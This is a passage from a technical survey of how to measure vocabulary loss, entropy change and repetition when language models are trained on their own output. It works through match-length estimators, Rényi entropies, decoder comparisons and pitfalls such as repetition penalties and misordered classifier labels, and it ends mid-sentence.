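The four-token example shows how truncation can do this. The human shares are 0.5 for "river", 0.25 for "house" and 0.125 each for "quarry" and "weir". Top-p sampling at 0.8 keeps "river", "house" and one of the two rarer words, say "quarry". A model that learns the truncated distribution exactly gives these words probabilities of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. "River" and "house" alone then add up to more than 0.8, so the next round of sampling drops "quarry" and leaves probabilities of two thirds and one third. Entropy falls from 1.75 bits to 1.38 and then to 0.92.

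Human writers still use "quarry" or "weir" a quarter of the time. If a model assigns each a probability of 0.001, its entropy is about 0.94 bits, but its cross-entropy on human text is 3.18 bits. Its reference perplexity rises from 3.4 to about 9, almost entirely because of the two words that truncation removed. A human passage contains many such words, and the model assigns a tiny probability to each.

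Next-token entropy on human text can rise or fall as a model's predictions get worse. In a separate set of GPT-2 runs, Srivastava sampled at temperature 1 without truncation. After nine generations, reference perplexity was 3.8 times its starting value, and average next-token entropy on human text had risen by 0.75 bits. Training on text sampled at high temperatures also raised this entropy, and damaged predictions far more.

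The method of averaging can also change the result. In the untruncated runs, Srivastava converted each context's entropy h to a number of equally likely options, 2ʰ, and then averaged those numbers. That average fell by 25 tokens, although the average entropy had risen. This can happen because the few contexts with many options dominate the average of 2ʰ. Suppose a model's entropy is 1 bit in one context and 9 bits in another, and later it is 5 and 7 bits. The average entropy rises from 5 to 6 bits, but the numbers of options go from 2 and 512 to 32 and 128, so their average falls from 257 to 80.

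### Estimating the entropy rate from repeated phrases

An auditor who has only the generated text can't compute next-token entropy, and word counts leave out word order. Match lengths offer another approach. For each position i in a text, let Λᵢ be the length of the shortest phrase starting there that does not occur anywhere earlier in the text. It is one word longer than the longest phrase that does occur earlier. For a text of n words, the estimate in bits per word is

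Ĥ = n log₂ n / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λₙ).

Take the eight words "the sea rose and the sea fell back":

| Position | Word | Shortest phrase not found earlier | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | the | 1 |
| 2 | sea | sea | 1 |
| 3 | rose | rose | 1 |
| 4 | and | and | 1 |
| 5 | the | the sea fell | 3 |
| 6 | sea | sea fell | 2 |
| 7 | fell | fell | 1 |
| 8 | back | back | 1 |

The lengths add up to 11, so the estimate is 8 × 3 / 11, or 2.18 bits per word. If all eight words were different, the sum would be 8 and the estimate 3 bits. In "the sea rose and the sea rose and", the later matches run to the end of the text, so the number of remaining words limits Λ. The lengths are 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the estimate is 1.71 bits.

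The formula works because more predictable sources repeat longer phrases. If a source has an entropy rate of H bits per word, a typical phrase of L words has a probability of about 2 to the power −HL. A text of n words is likely to contain an earlier copy of the phrase only if that probability is above roughly 1/n, so matches are typically up to about (log₂ n)/H words long. Dividing log₂ n by the average match length therefore gives an estimate of H.

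The estimate is too high for short texts because early positions have little preceding text to match. The four-word loop has a true entropy rate of zero if it continues forever, but its estimate is 1.71 bits after eight words and about 0.04 bits after 1,024. Its word-frequency entropy stays at 2 bits throughout. To deal with the bias in short texts, Mitchell used only the first 1,500 words of each document and discarded shorter documents. This makes documents comparable but does not remove the error.

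Kontoyiannis, Algoet and colleagues (1998) proved in *Nonparametric Entropy Estimation for Stationary Processes and Random Fields* that a family of such estimators converges to the true entropy rate. Their proof needs a mixing condition, which limits how strongly the past can determine later words. Mitchell states the result more broadly, for any stationary ergodic process, which is roughly a source whose statistics stay constant and can be estimated from any one long sample. A document that changes subject may not meet even this broader condition, so its score is better treated as a measure of repetition than as a true entropy rate.

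The method takes little compute and needs no training, an advantage that Kontoyiannis (1996) noted when applying it to English texts. Mitchell's code scores a 1,500-word document in under 10 milliseconds, and the open-source package *ProcessEntropy* provides the tokenizer and match-length routines used to compute the published values.

### How well match lengths track next-token entropy

Mitchell tested whether the match-length estimate could replace next-token entropy when a model's probabilities are unavailable. GPT-4o wrote 200 documents in four styles (encyclopaedic, creative, scientific and conversational) at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, and 197 had usable probabilities. Mitchell fitted a regression with a separate baseline for each style. Each additional bit of next-token entropy was associated with an average increase of 0.924 bits in the match-length estimate. The regression accounted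 for about three quarters of the variation between documents (R² = 0.746).

The slope was similar in all four styles. The relationship was also positive when a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, supplied the next-token entropies, for documents from GPT-4o and from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Next-token entropy is in bits per token and the match-length estimate is in bits per word, so the two scales are not interchangeable even with a slope close to one. If the R² includes the separate baselines, as is usual, some of it reflects differences between styles. Creative writing scores high on both measures and scientific writing scores low, so the two would agree to some extent even if neither could rank two scientific articles.

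The relationship nearly disappeared on 80 documents that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote before any recursive training. The correlation was 0.18, too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. Mitchell attributes this to topic familiarity. Llama's next-token entropy was low on topics that its original training had covered well and high on unfamiliar ones, with differences of up to 7 bits. Two documents on the same topic had almost the same entropy.

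How familiar a text is to a model has little to do with how much the text repeats itself. A model reciting a memorised page is nearly certain of every token, so its next-token entropy is close to zero. If the page contains no repeated phrases, its match-length estimate is still as high as that of any other varied page, because the calculation doesn't use anything the model learned in training. When most of the variation in next-token entropy comes from differences in how familiar the topics are, it hides any link between entropy and repetition. One round of fine-tuning on 40 documents almost eliminated these differences, reducing the standard deviation of next-token entropy from 2.17 bits to 0.13.

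Mitchell then fine-tuned the same Llama model on its own output for six generations and compared documents only with others on the same topic, which removes fixed differences in familiarity between topics. The rank correlation, which compares how the two measures order the documents, was 0.454, and it was positive for 30 of the 39 topics. This gives some support for using match lengths to follow this kind of degradation. However, two measures that both fall during a run will correlate across generations even if they are otherwise unrelated, and Llama's next-token entropy had already dropped steeply after the first round. Each generation also had only two documents per topic.

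In another test, a model repeatedly rephrased existing documents. Average next-token entropy and the average match-length score fell at nearly the same rate, but within a generation their rankings of the documents were unrelated. A match-length score can therefore track a generation's average entropy without being a reliable substitute for next-token entropy when comparing individual documents. This matters for filters that select training text by entropy.

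The individual documents show that the estimate is best at detecting repetition. A generation-0 essay on the kindness of strangers scored 4.72 bits per word. A generation-6 essay on the same topic scored 0.08, and its second half alternated between two almost identical paragraphs until it reached the length limit. But a scientific article on graphene membranes started at only 1.65 bits, so a cutoff of 2 bits would have flagged it before any recursive training. Scores also differ between models. After six generations, the average was 0.79 bits for the eight-billion-parameter Llama and 2.12 bits for a three-billion-parameter version under the same procedure. An alarm threshold therefore has to be based on the same model's generation-0 text, with separate baselines for each kind of writing.

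## Measuring vocabulary loss and the dominance of common words

Word-frequency entropy depends on how many different words a text contains and how evenly it uses them. If a model loses words but uses the rest more evenly, as GPT-2 did under recursive training, entropy may hardly change or may even rise. A table of word counts is enough to measure the two effects separately.

### Four statistics from word counts

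Richness is the number of distinct words in a text of stated length. The type-token ratio divides richness by the total number of words, so "the cat saw the dog", with four distinct words among five, scores 0.8. Maximum token frequency is the share of the text taken by its most common token, here 40% for "the". (In tests of factual accuracy, "maximum frequency" can instead mean how often a model picks its favourite multiple-choice option, which is a different quantity.)

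The statistician Udny Yule proposed a fourth measure, K, in 1944. If word w occurs f(w) times in a text of N words, then

K = 10,000 × (Σ f(w)² − N) / N².

Yule's K is roughly 10,000 times the chance that two words picked from different places in the text are the same, so a higher K means a more repetitive vocabulary. Yule hoped it would identify authors. Tanaka-Ishii and Aihara (2015), in *Computational Constancy Measures of Texts*, found that it can't, but that it settles at a stable value as a text gets longer. Richness, by contrast, keeps growing because new words keep appearing, and the type-token ratio keeps falling because they appear more and more slowly.

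### How the Rényi entropies connect them

The Rényi entropies, the family that includes collision entropy, have one adjustable number, the order α:

H_α = log₂(Σ p(w)^α) / (1 − α),

where p(w) is the share of the text taken by word w. Raising the shares to a higher power gives common words more weight. Orders 1 and infinity are limits of the formula. The last two columns of the table compare a text of six words, one with a share of 0.5 and five with 0.1 each, with a text of five equally common words.

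| Order | Usual name | Calculation | Six words | Five words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Log richness | log₂ of the number of distinct words | 2.58 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 1 | Shannon entropy | −Σ p log₂ p | 2.16 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 2 | Collision entropy | −log₂ Σ p² | 1.74 bits | 2.32 bits |
| ∞ | Min-entropy | −log₂ of the largest share | 1.00 bit | 2.32 bits |

Suppose a model's output changes from the six-word text to the five-word one. Order 0 falls because the output has lost a word. Every other order rises, and the rise is larger at higher orders because the dominant word has gone from half the text to a fifth. Someone who measured only Shannon entropy could conclude that the output had become more varied, and would not see that a word was missing.

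The other statistics belong to the same family. Min-entropy is the negative logarithm of the maximum token frequency. Tanaka-Ishii and Aihara showed that K is essentially collision entropy. For texts of equal length, K falls exactly when collision entropy rises. If both example texts have 100 words, K falls from 2,900 to 1,900. In the theory of Seddik and colleagues, every entropy in the table is zero at total collapse.

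Some orders take far more text to estimate accurately than others. Srivastava drew random samples of 13,000 words from the word frequencies of a text generated by GPT-2. On average, a sample contained only 31% of the text's distinct words, which made the estimate of richness 1.69 bits too low. The estimate of collision entropy was only 0.013 bits too low.

### Early evidence of falling diversity

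Researchers usually expect recursive training to make common patterns overrepresented while rare ones fade, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* describes. Diversity measures of every order would then fall together. Early evidence largely fits this expectation. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a larger version of OPT-125m, on three writing tasks for six rounds. They trained the first model on human text, and each later one was a fresh copy of OPT-350M trained only on its predecessor's output. The table shows scores for the first and sixth models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

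| Measure | News summaries | Scientific abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 5.99 → 3.66 | 2.06 → 1.69 | 0.84 → 0.61 |
| Distinct three-word phrases, as a share of all | 68.5 → 49.2 | 48.3 → 29.5 | 44.2 → 38.6 |
| Syntactic diversity | 1.65 → 0.82 | 3.80 → 4.10 | 4.23 → 1.96 |
| Semantic diversity | 47.2 → 46.6 | 39.4 → 37.1 | 41.4 → 42.5 |

Syntactic diversity is the average difference between the grammatical structures of sentences, and semantic diversity is the average difference between their meanings, as another neural network represents them. Vocabulary shrank in all three tasks. Syntactic diversity fell substantially in the stories and summaries, but in the abstracts it rose for several rounds before falling part of the way back. Semantic diversity stayed about the same, although Guo and colleagues noticed that consecutive sentences fitted together less well.

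All three tasks used truncated sampling at temperatures between 0.3 and 0.7, so the experiment can't separate the effect of recursive training from the effect of the sampler.

### Srivastava's experiment with sampling temperature

Srivastava varied the sampler settings of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), testing 20 combinations of temperature and top-p. Each combination had five runs with different random seeds, and each run lasted nine generations, for a total of 900 rounds of generation and training.

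In every round, the model continued 256 short extracts from English books, with at most 176 new tokens each, and then trained on the result for two passes. To measure a model, Srivastava sampled a separate text from it, always at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95, so differences between two models' texts came from the models and not from the sampling settings.

Without truncation, the outcome depends strongly on temperature. The table gives the average change from generation 0 to generation 9, with the texts from each run cut to equal length.

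| Training temperature | Distinct words | Shannon entropy | Collision entropy | Min-entropy | Reference perplexity, relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −95% | −3.39 | −1.50 | −0.59 | 11.6× |
| 0.90 | −87% | −2.26 | −0.89 | −0.23 | 7.8× |
| 1.00 | −43% | +0.08 | +0.94 | +0.93 | 3.8× |
| 1.10 | +85% | +3.14 | +4.87 | +4.16 | 8.1× |
| 1.25 | +172% | +4.36 | +6.62 | +6.66 | 45.0× |
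| 1.50 | +248% | +4.87 | +7.25 | +7.37 | 109.8× |

Every measure falls at low training temperatures and rises at high ones, but the change from loss to gain happens at a different temperature for each: 0.927 for min-entropy, 0.962 for collision entropy, 0.997 for Shannon entropy and 1.035 for richness. Between 0.927 and 1.035, a range that includes ordinary sampling at temperature 1, the trained model uses fewer distinct words than generation 0, but its most common word is less dominant.

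Srivastava estimated these temperatures by drawing straight lines between the nearest tested ones, which were 0.02 to 0.05 apart. The third decimal means little, since adding more temperatures moved the collision-entropy estimate from 0.949 to 0.962. The order is more secure, because it held in all 4,000 random resamplings of the five seeds and in a repeat with five new seeds. Srivastava fixed the analysis for the repeat in advance, and its crossings were at 0.906, 0.962, 0.999 and 1.032.

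### What happened at temperature 1

In the first 13,000 words of each text, generation 9 used 24% fewer distinct words than generation 0, but its collision entropy was 0.91 bits higher. In the longer texts, "the" fell from 4.94% of all words to 1.81%. Maximum token frequency fell only to 2.63%, because "to" or "of" replaced "the" as the most common word. Tracking only the share of "the" would therefore overstate the drop in maximum token frequency.

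The more even word use came entirely from a few very common words. The ten most common words of generation 0, all function words such as "the", "to" and "and", account for 104% of the fall in collision probability, and the other words slightly offset it. When Srivastava removed the 50 most common words, all four entropies of the remaining words had fallen: richness by 0.97 bits, Shannon entropy by 0.97, collision entropy by 0.39 and min-entropy by 0.69. The words that carry most of the content had therefore become fewer and less evenly used.

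A smaller share of "the" isn't an improvement in itself, since English sentences need articles and prepositions. Word counts can't show whether the text has become less grammatical.

The direction of an entropy change is a poor guide to how much damage a model has taken. Perplexity was lowest at temperature 1 and rose on both sides of it, and the models with by far the largest vocabularies were also the worst at predicting human text. Partial improvements in entropy can mislead too. With top-p at 0.6, raising the training temperature from 1 to 1.18 reduced the loss of collision entropy from 1.49 to 1.26 bits, but reference perplexity rose from 11.6 to 37.3 times its starting value. Fine-tuning on human text can also reduce richness while raising min-entropy, so even that combination doesn't identify a damaged model.

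### Why the orders might cross at different temperatures

If a model learned only word frequencies and each generation had unlimited text, diversity of every order above zero would fall at temperatures below 1 and rise at temperatures above 1, while richness would not change. With limited samples, sampling noise removes rare words, so keeping richness constant may require a temperature slightly above 1.

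That explanation fails for collision entropy. In a large sample, noise tends to lower collision entropy as well, so its crossing should also be above 1, but in GPT-2 it was at 0.962. Srivastava also simulated a simple model that repeatedly adjusts its word frequencies for temperature, draws 13,000 words and refits, with a little probability spread over the whole vocabulary. Its crossings were at 0.993 for min-entropy, 0.994 for collision entropy, 1.005 for Shannon entropy and 1.129 for richness. Richness again comes last, but the simulation doesn't predict the temperatures for GPT-2 or reliably separate the two lowest crossings. Nobody has yet derived the order of the crossings in neural networks from theory.

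The range also varies with the model and training method. It was 0.94 to 1.02 for OLMo-2-1B, an open model about twelve times the size of GPT-2, and 0.98 to 1.05 for a German GPT-2. For the original GPT-2, it fell to 0.88–0.96 when Srivastava used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Smaller training sets in the LoRA temperature experiment may account for some of that shift. Temperature 1 is above the LoRA range, and in a separate comparison at that temperature, GPT-2 with LoRA ended with 46% more distinct words than it started with. Truncation moves the range up. With top-p at 0.8, min-entropy turned at about 1.07 and richness at 1.24.

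The difference between samplers was more consistent than the direction in which entropy changed. Srivastava tested ten settings, covering five languages and several model families, both with top-p at 0.8 and with no truncation. In every setting and at every order tested, all three truncated runs ended with lower entropy than all three untruncated ones. But the models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and were trained on literary text.

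### How text length can reverse the result

Srivastava recomputed the change in vocabulary richness on shorter and longer opening sections of the same texts, and the temperature-1 models showed a loss only when the sections were long enough. These changes are given as percentages instead of bits.

| Words counted | Change in distinct words, generation 0 to 9 | Runs with lower richness and higher min-entropy |
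|---|---|---|
| 250 | +22% | 0 of 5 |
| 1,000 | +14% | 0 of 5 |
| 2,000 | +6% | 1 of 5 |
| 3,000 | −2% | 3 of 5 |
| 5,000 | −9% | 4 of 5 |
| 8,000 | −16% | 5 of 5 |
| 13,000 | −24% | 5 of 5 |
| 40,000 | −39% | 5 of 5 |

In every run, generation 9 had more distinct words than generation 0 in samples of up to 1,000 words, largely because it repeats common words less. At the frequencies above, "the" appears about twelve times in 250 words from generation 0 and four or five times in 250 words from generation 9. Other words fill the freed places, and many of them have not yet appeared in such a short sample. In a long sample, nearly all the common words have already appeared, so the number of distinct words depends on how many rare ones the model still produces.

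Cutting texts to equal length is necessary but can still understate the loss. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), which measures the variety of claims that models make, explains that a sample may capture nearly everything a narrow model can produce but only a fraction of what a varied model can, so samples of equal size understate the difference between them. The alternative is to compare samples with equal coverage, meaning the same estimated chance that the next word is one the sample already contains. A simple estimate of coverage is one minus the share of the text made up of words that occur only once.

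Srivastava compared richness at equal length and at equal coverage, both at temperature 1. At an equal length of about 69,000 words, richness fell by 0.81 bits, or 43%. Generation 9 needed only about 15,000 words to match generation 0's full-length coverage, and at equal coverage richness fell by 1.91 bits, or 73%.

### Words, characters or tokens

The unit counted can determine whether a text seems to gain or lose variety. Srivastava's clearest example is Wenzhong, a Chinese model based on GPT-2, where the natural unit was the Chinese character. At generation 0, Chinese characters made up 85% of the text, excluding spaces. After nine generations at temperature 1.1, they made up 2.2%, and at 1.25 only 397 Chinese characters remained in the whole sample. The model had switched to fragments of Latin-script text.

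An entropy computed from a few hundred leftover Chinese characters describes almost none of the output, so a count of Chinese characters needs to include their share of the text. In the same texts, collision entropy over all characters falls at every temperature, because the Latin alphabet has few letters. Over the model's own tokens, it rises by 3.61 bits at temperature 1.1, because those few letters combine into thousands of different tokens.

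The tokenizer may have made this model especially vulnerable. Only 51 of its 50,257 basic tokens contain a Chinese character when decoded separately, and the model builds each of the other characters from several tokens. High temperatures therefore favour the Latin fragments that make up most of the vocabulary.

Entropy measures for phrases and single words can also move in opposite directions. In the English runs at temperature 1, the min-entropy of single words rose by 0.93 bits, while that of three-word phrases fell by 0.83 bits. Single words became more evenly used, but generated loops such as "haydn haydn haydn" made a few phrases much more common.

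### Sampler settings that change the measurement

Collision entropy fell in nine of Srivastava's ten settings under top-p truncation at 0.8. The apparent exception was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model tuned to follow instructions, whose collision entropy rose even though it lost 59% of its distinct words.

The cause was a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes the sampler less likely to pick any token already in the context. Srivastava's code specified only temperature, top-p and top-k, and took every other setting, including the penalty, from the model's configuration file. The penalty affected both the training text and the measurements. Srivastava then repeated the runs with the penalty off.

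| Change from generation 0 to 9, top-p 0.8 | Penalty of 1.1 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | −59% | −86% |
| Collision entropy | +0.47 bits | −1.18 bits |
| Min-entropy | +1.62 bits | −0.19 bits |
| Reference perplexity, relative to start | 21.8× | 10.8× |

Without the penalty, the model behaved like the others. With it, much of the vocabulary loss was hidden, and reference perplexity rose about twice as much. The penalty also raised collision entropy at generation 0 from 6.57 to 7.62 bits, so someone who turned it off partway through a run would record a fall of about one bit even if the model hadn't changed.

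The sampler used for measurement can affect the results even when its settings are known. For the English GPT-2 models trained at temperature 1, Shannon entropy over the full-length texts rose by 0.22 bits when Srivastava measured with top-p at 0.9 and fell by 0.13 bits without truncation. With either sampler, richness fell and min-entropy rose in every run.

### More varied words, simpler sentences

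The type-token ratio is often computed over windows of 100 words so that texts of different lengths can be compared, but each window is still a short sample. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, trained five models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on their own output for ten rounds and tracked 17 features of the generated text. In GPT-2, the average number of distinct words per 100 rose from 89 to 98, while self-perplexity fell by 68%. Words and sentences also became longer or more elaborate by several standard measures.

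Connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled in frequency, and hedges such as "perhaps" rose by 44%, but question marks fell by 92%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. Liu proposes that how a linguistic feature's frequency changes depends mainly on its structural depth, the number of nested grammatical relations it requires. A writer can add "however" to almost any sentence, but must rearrange a clause to make it passive.

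Across all five models, how fast a feature declined correlated more strongly with depth (0.54) than with how common the feature was at the start (0.23). When Liu fine-tuned GPT-2 on fresh human text for the same number of rounds, the correlation with depth was close to zero, so fine-tuning alone is unlikely to have produced the pattern.

Liu's sampler used a repetition penalty of 1.1, the same value that gave Srivastava misleading results, and the penalty probably inflated the number of distinct words per window. Generation 0 already scored 89, compared with 75 in Srivastava's GPT-2 runs, which had no penalty. But the ratio rose in those runs too, reaching 84 at temperature 1, even as the number of distinct words in the full texts fell by 43%. The rise in short windows therefore doesn't depend on the penalty.

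The evidence on syntax is less firm. Liu's prompts all began statements, which discourages questions, and the passive detector found only about a third of the passives. The pattern also varied between models. In Pythia-2.8B, the largest model, clause-level features fell by only 3% on average, and the main change was a large increase in surface markers. In GPT-2 runs at temperature 1 without truncation, surface markers fell by about 11% after five generations and clause-level features by 27%, so the increase in connectives seems to depend on the sampler. Three shorter GPT-2 runs with different seeds gave correlations with depth of only 0.09 to 0.18. Liu advises against using the pattern as an early warning on a single short run.

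### A measurement recipe

1. Choose one measurement sampler and keep it for the whole run, whatever sampler produces the training text. Temperature 1 with top-p at 0.95 is a reasonable choice. Set top-k and the repetition penalty explicitly, with both switched off, so that the model's configuration file can't supply them. Use the same prompts for every generation, but give each request its own random seed and change the seeds each generation. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found that sharing the same random draws across requests and replaying them every generation can destroy a model's variety within three generations.

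2. Generate at least 13,000 words from generation 0 and from each later generation. Take several samples from generation 0 with different seeds to find out how much the measures vary by chance. In Srivastava's untrained controls, min-entropy moved by as much as 0.24 bits at this length, and the other orders by up to 0.15.

3. Fix the counting rules: the unit, the treatment of capitals and punctuation, and the tokenizer version. Record what share of the text the chosen unit covers, especially for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

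4. Cut all texts to the same number of words. Compute richness, Shannon entropy, collision entropy and maximum token frequency from the same table of counts, and note which word is the most common. Report each as a change from generation 0. For richness, add a second text length or a comparison at equal coverage.

5. Repeat the calculation without generation 0's 50 most common words, cutting the remaining texts to equal length again. This shows whether a rise in entropy comes only from function words.

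6. Put reference perplexity next to these results, along with counts of a few sentence structures such as questions, passives and relative clauses. If richness falls while the higher orders rise, report both changes, because an average of them could come out near zero.

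## Scoring repetition and gibberish, and ruling out the sampler

Word counts ignore word order, so they can't distinguish a model that loops on one phrase from one that uses the same words in varied sentences. Repetition scores count sequences of words, so they detect loops well, but they give random words an excellent score. A fault in the sampling software can also produce repetition that looks like model collapse.

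### Counting repeated sequences

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of n-word sequences. It equals 1 if no sequence repeats, and one minus distinct-n is the share of sequences that repeat an earlier one. Four words is a useful length because ordinary prose often repeats pairs such as "of the" but rarely repeats a four-word sequence.

In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on synthetic text alone. They print a passage from the eighth generation that contains "to the neighboring kingdoms" once, followed by "of the neighboring kingdoms" four times in a row. Those 20 words contain 17 four-word sequences.

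| Starting position | Sequence | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | to the neighboring kingdoms | 1 |
| 2, 6, 10, 14 | the neighboring kingdoms of | 4 |
| 3, 7, 11, 15 | neighboring kingdoms of the | 4 |
| 4, 8, 12, 16 | kingdoms of the neighboring | 4 |
| 5, 9, 13, 17 | of the neighboring kingdoms | 4 |

Five different sequences out of 17 give a distinct-4 of 0.29. If the loop ran to 64 words, there would still be only five different sequences, but out of 61, and the score would be 0.08. Distinct-n, like richness, should therefore be compared only between texts of equal length.

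Self-BLEU measures how much a model's documents resemble one another. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that combines the shares of a text's one- to four-word sequences that also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each document against the model's other documents and averages the results, so a high score means the documents are alike. Repetition within a document is a separate fault that needs a different score.

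| Output for 100 different prompts | Distinct-4 within each document | Distinct-4 over all documents | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One varied paragraph, copied 100 times | High | 0.01 or less | Maximum |
| A different loop in each document | Very low | Very low | Low or moderate |
| Sensible, varied documents | High | High | Moderate |
| Random words | High | High | Very low |

The self-BLEU of human text is a better target than the lowest possible score. Researchers usually treat a low self-BLEU as a sign of diversity, but by that standard random words would rank above human writing.

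Some studies combine several n-gram lengths. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) reports a diversity score that should be the product of distinct-2, distinct-3 and distinct-4. The printed formula instead multiplies the shares of repeats, which would give a text with no repetition a score of zero. This is a misprint, since the paper reports scores of 88.8 out of 100 for human text and below 1 for the most repetitive model. For the looping passage above, the correct product is about 2 out of 100 and the printed formula gives 38, so running new code on such a passage quickly exposes the mistake.

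Some human writing is also repetitive. *SynthSentry* (Myakala and Namburi, 2026) includes legal documents, clinical notes and source code in its tests for false positives, because a detector based on lexical diversity and n-grams could misclassify them as synthetic. Like match-length scores, repetition scores therefore need a separate generation-0 baseline for each kind of writing.

### Gibberish scores and their label order

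Gibberish scores usually come from a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a public classifier with four categories when they trained GPT-2 on news articles it had generated. A copy of the classifier's documentation on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, gives an example of each category.

| Category | Example | Score in *Bias Amplification* | Raw label number |
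|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | "dfdfer fgerfow2e0d" | 0 | 2 |
| Word salad | "madhur old punjab pickle chennai" | 1 | 3 |
| Mild gibberish | "Madhur study in a teacher" | 2 | 1 |
| Clean | "I love this website" | 3 | 0 |

The raw numbers come from the configuration file of a copy on Hugging Face and follow the alphabetical order of the category names, so averaging them is meaningless. If a model's output went from pure word salad to pure noise, the average would fall from 3 to 2, and someone who assumed that higher numbers meant worse text would wrongly record an improvement.

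Wang and colleagues average their scores over the sentences of an article, and a higher average means better text. Keisha and colleagues list the categories in the same order and describe scores that fall as the output decays into symbols, but the caption of their table of sample passages refers to "rising gibberish scores". A reported rise is ambiguous unless the study states whether higher scores mean better or worse text. Reporting the percentage of sentences in each category avoids this problem.

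The documentation lists 97% accuracy on the classifier's own validation data, but this may not carry over to long passages of generated prose. The developer built the classifier to screen messages to chatbots, and its configuration file sets a maximum length of eight tokens, which suggests that the training examples were very short.

Studies also disagree about whether repetition counts as gibberish, so a gibberish score can't replace a repetition score. Wang and colleagues chose the classifier partly because looping text is easy to predict, which distorts perplexity. But a classifier that scores one sentence at a time may rate every copy of a good sentence as clean. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), a language model labels each minute of a speech model's transcript, and the definition of gibberish explicitly excludes repetition, off-topic replies and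 factual errors on their own.

### How a loop feeds itself

Human writers reuse names and phrases, so a language model learns that words already in the context are likely to recur. If the model repeats a phrase by chance, the context contains two copies, which can make a third more likely. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020) that a phrase's probability tends to rise with each repetition. They proposed top-p (nucleus) sampling to generate less repetitive text without admitting very improbable tokens.

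This can trap a model in a loop. If the chance of leaving is one half after every repetition, the model will eventually leave. But if the chance starts at one half and halves with each further repetition, the probability of never leaving is ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, or about 29%. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, is more vulnerable because it can't leave by chance once the repeated phrase has become the most probable continuation.

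Copying is also one of the first things a network learns. *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation* (2023) describes a small GPT-2 trained from scratch on 1,000 Wikipedia extracts. Early in training, about 90% of its predictions were tokens already in the context. Its accuracy improved faster where the correct token was a repeat.

Recursive training can reinforce this tendency, because loops in one generation's output become training text for the next. In *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models*, Herel and Mikolov (2024) tested whether a model could keep learning by training on its own output, much as people build on their earlier thoughts. Extended self-training instead damaged GPT-2's performance and made its output repetitive.

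### Six decoders, two kinds of damage

Drayson and colleagues tested how the decoder, the rule for choosing each token, affects recursive training. They used GPT-2 and SmolLM2 (360 million parameters). In each of nine generations, the current model read 256 tokens of a Wikipedia article and wrote the next 256, and the researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original model on these texts. The table shows GPT-2's results at generations 0 and 9. MAUVE uses another neural network's representations of generated and human texts to compare their distributions, and a score of 100 is a perfect match.

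| Decoder | Reference perplexity | Diversity | Self-BLEU | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 → 82.7 | 0.96 → 0.70 | 61.0 → 67.1 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Beam search | 29.3 → 78.1 | 16.8 → 10.9 | 61.5 → 67.6 | 0.9 → 1.3 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 29.2 → 44.6 | 87.8 → 25.1 | 33.5 → 54.6 | 94.2 → 22.7 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 29.3 → 48.4 | 84.6 → 70.2 | 38.8 → 42.1 | 95.2 → 70.0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 29.3 → 49.0 | 92.3 → 86.7 | 28.2 → 26.9 | 91.0 → 57.4 |
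| Plain sampling at temperature 1 | 29.3 → 58.6 | 94.9 → 99.8 | 24.1 → 6.8 | 90.2 → 7.2 |
| Human text | – | 88.8 | 42.9 | 100 |

Diversity fell with five of the six decoders. With plain sampling, it rose well above that of human text, while reference perplexity doubled and MAUVE fell almost to the level of the greedy decoder. Someone who tracked only repetition would have rated the plain-sampling model the best of the six. A monitor should therefore investigate when diversity moves away from that of human text in either direction.

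SmolLM2 showed the same split in diversity, but plain sampling did it little harm, raising diversity from 90.8 to 91.6 and perplexity only from 13.4 to 14.8, the smallest increase of any decoder. The rise in diversity therefore doesn't show the extent of the damage. Self-BLEU also needs a second measure beside it. With greedy decoding, SmolLM2's self-BLEU fell from 61.9 to 50.2, which alone would suggest more variety, but diversity within documents fell from 7.0 to 3.0.

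In GPT-2 runs that kept some human text in the training data, Drayson and colleagues measured the perplexity of each generation's output under the generation-0 model. The scores distinguished two kinds of damage. Under top-k sampling, the text became less varied and its scores became lower and more alike. Under plain sampling, the scores became higher and more spread out, with a long tail of high scores from incoherent text.

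### When every request gets the same random numbers

Repetition can also come from the software that generates the text. Liu and Han traced a rapid loss of diversity to the random seed in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. A seed is a number that starts a random number generator. The same seed produces the same sequence of draws, so researchers fix seeds to make experiments repeatable.

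To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number for each token in the vocabulary from an exponential distribution with an average of 1. It divides each token's probability by its random number and picks the token with the largest result. In the earlier four-token example, one set of draws might look like this.

| Token | Probability | Random draw | Probability ÷ draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 0.500 | 1.25 | 0.40 |
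| house | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| quarry | 0.125 | 0.10 | 1.25 |
| weir | 0.125 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

"Quarry" wins because of its small draw. With fresh draws each time, this procedure picks every token exactly as often as its probability requires. But if a token with probability p has a fixed draw x, and the other draws are random, its chance of winning is

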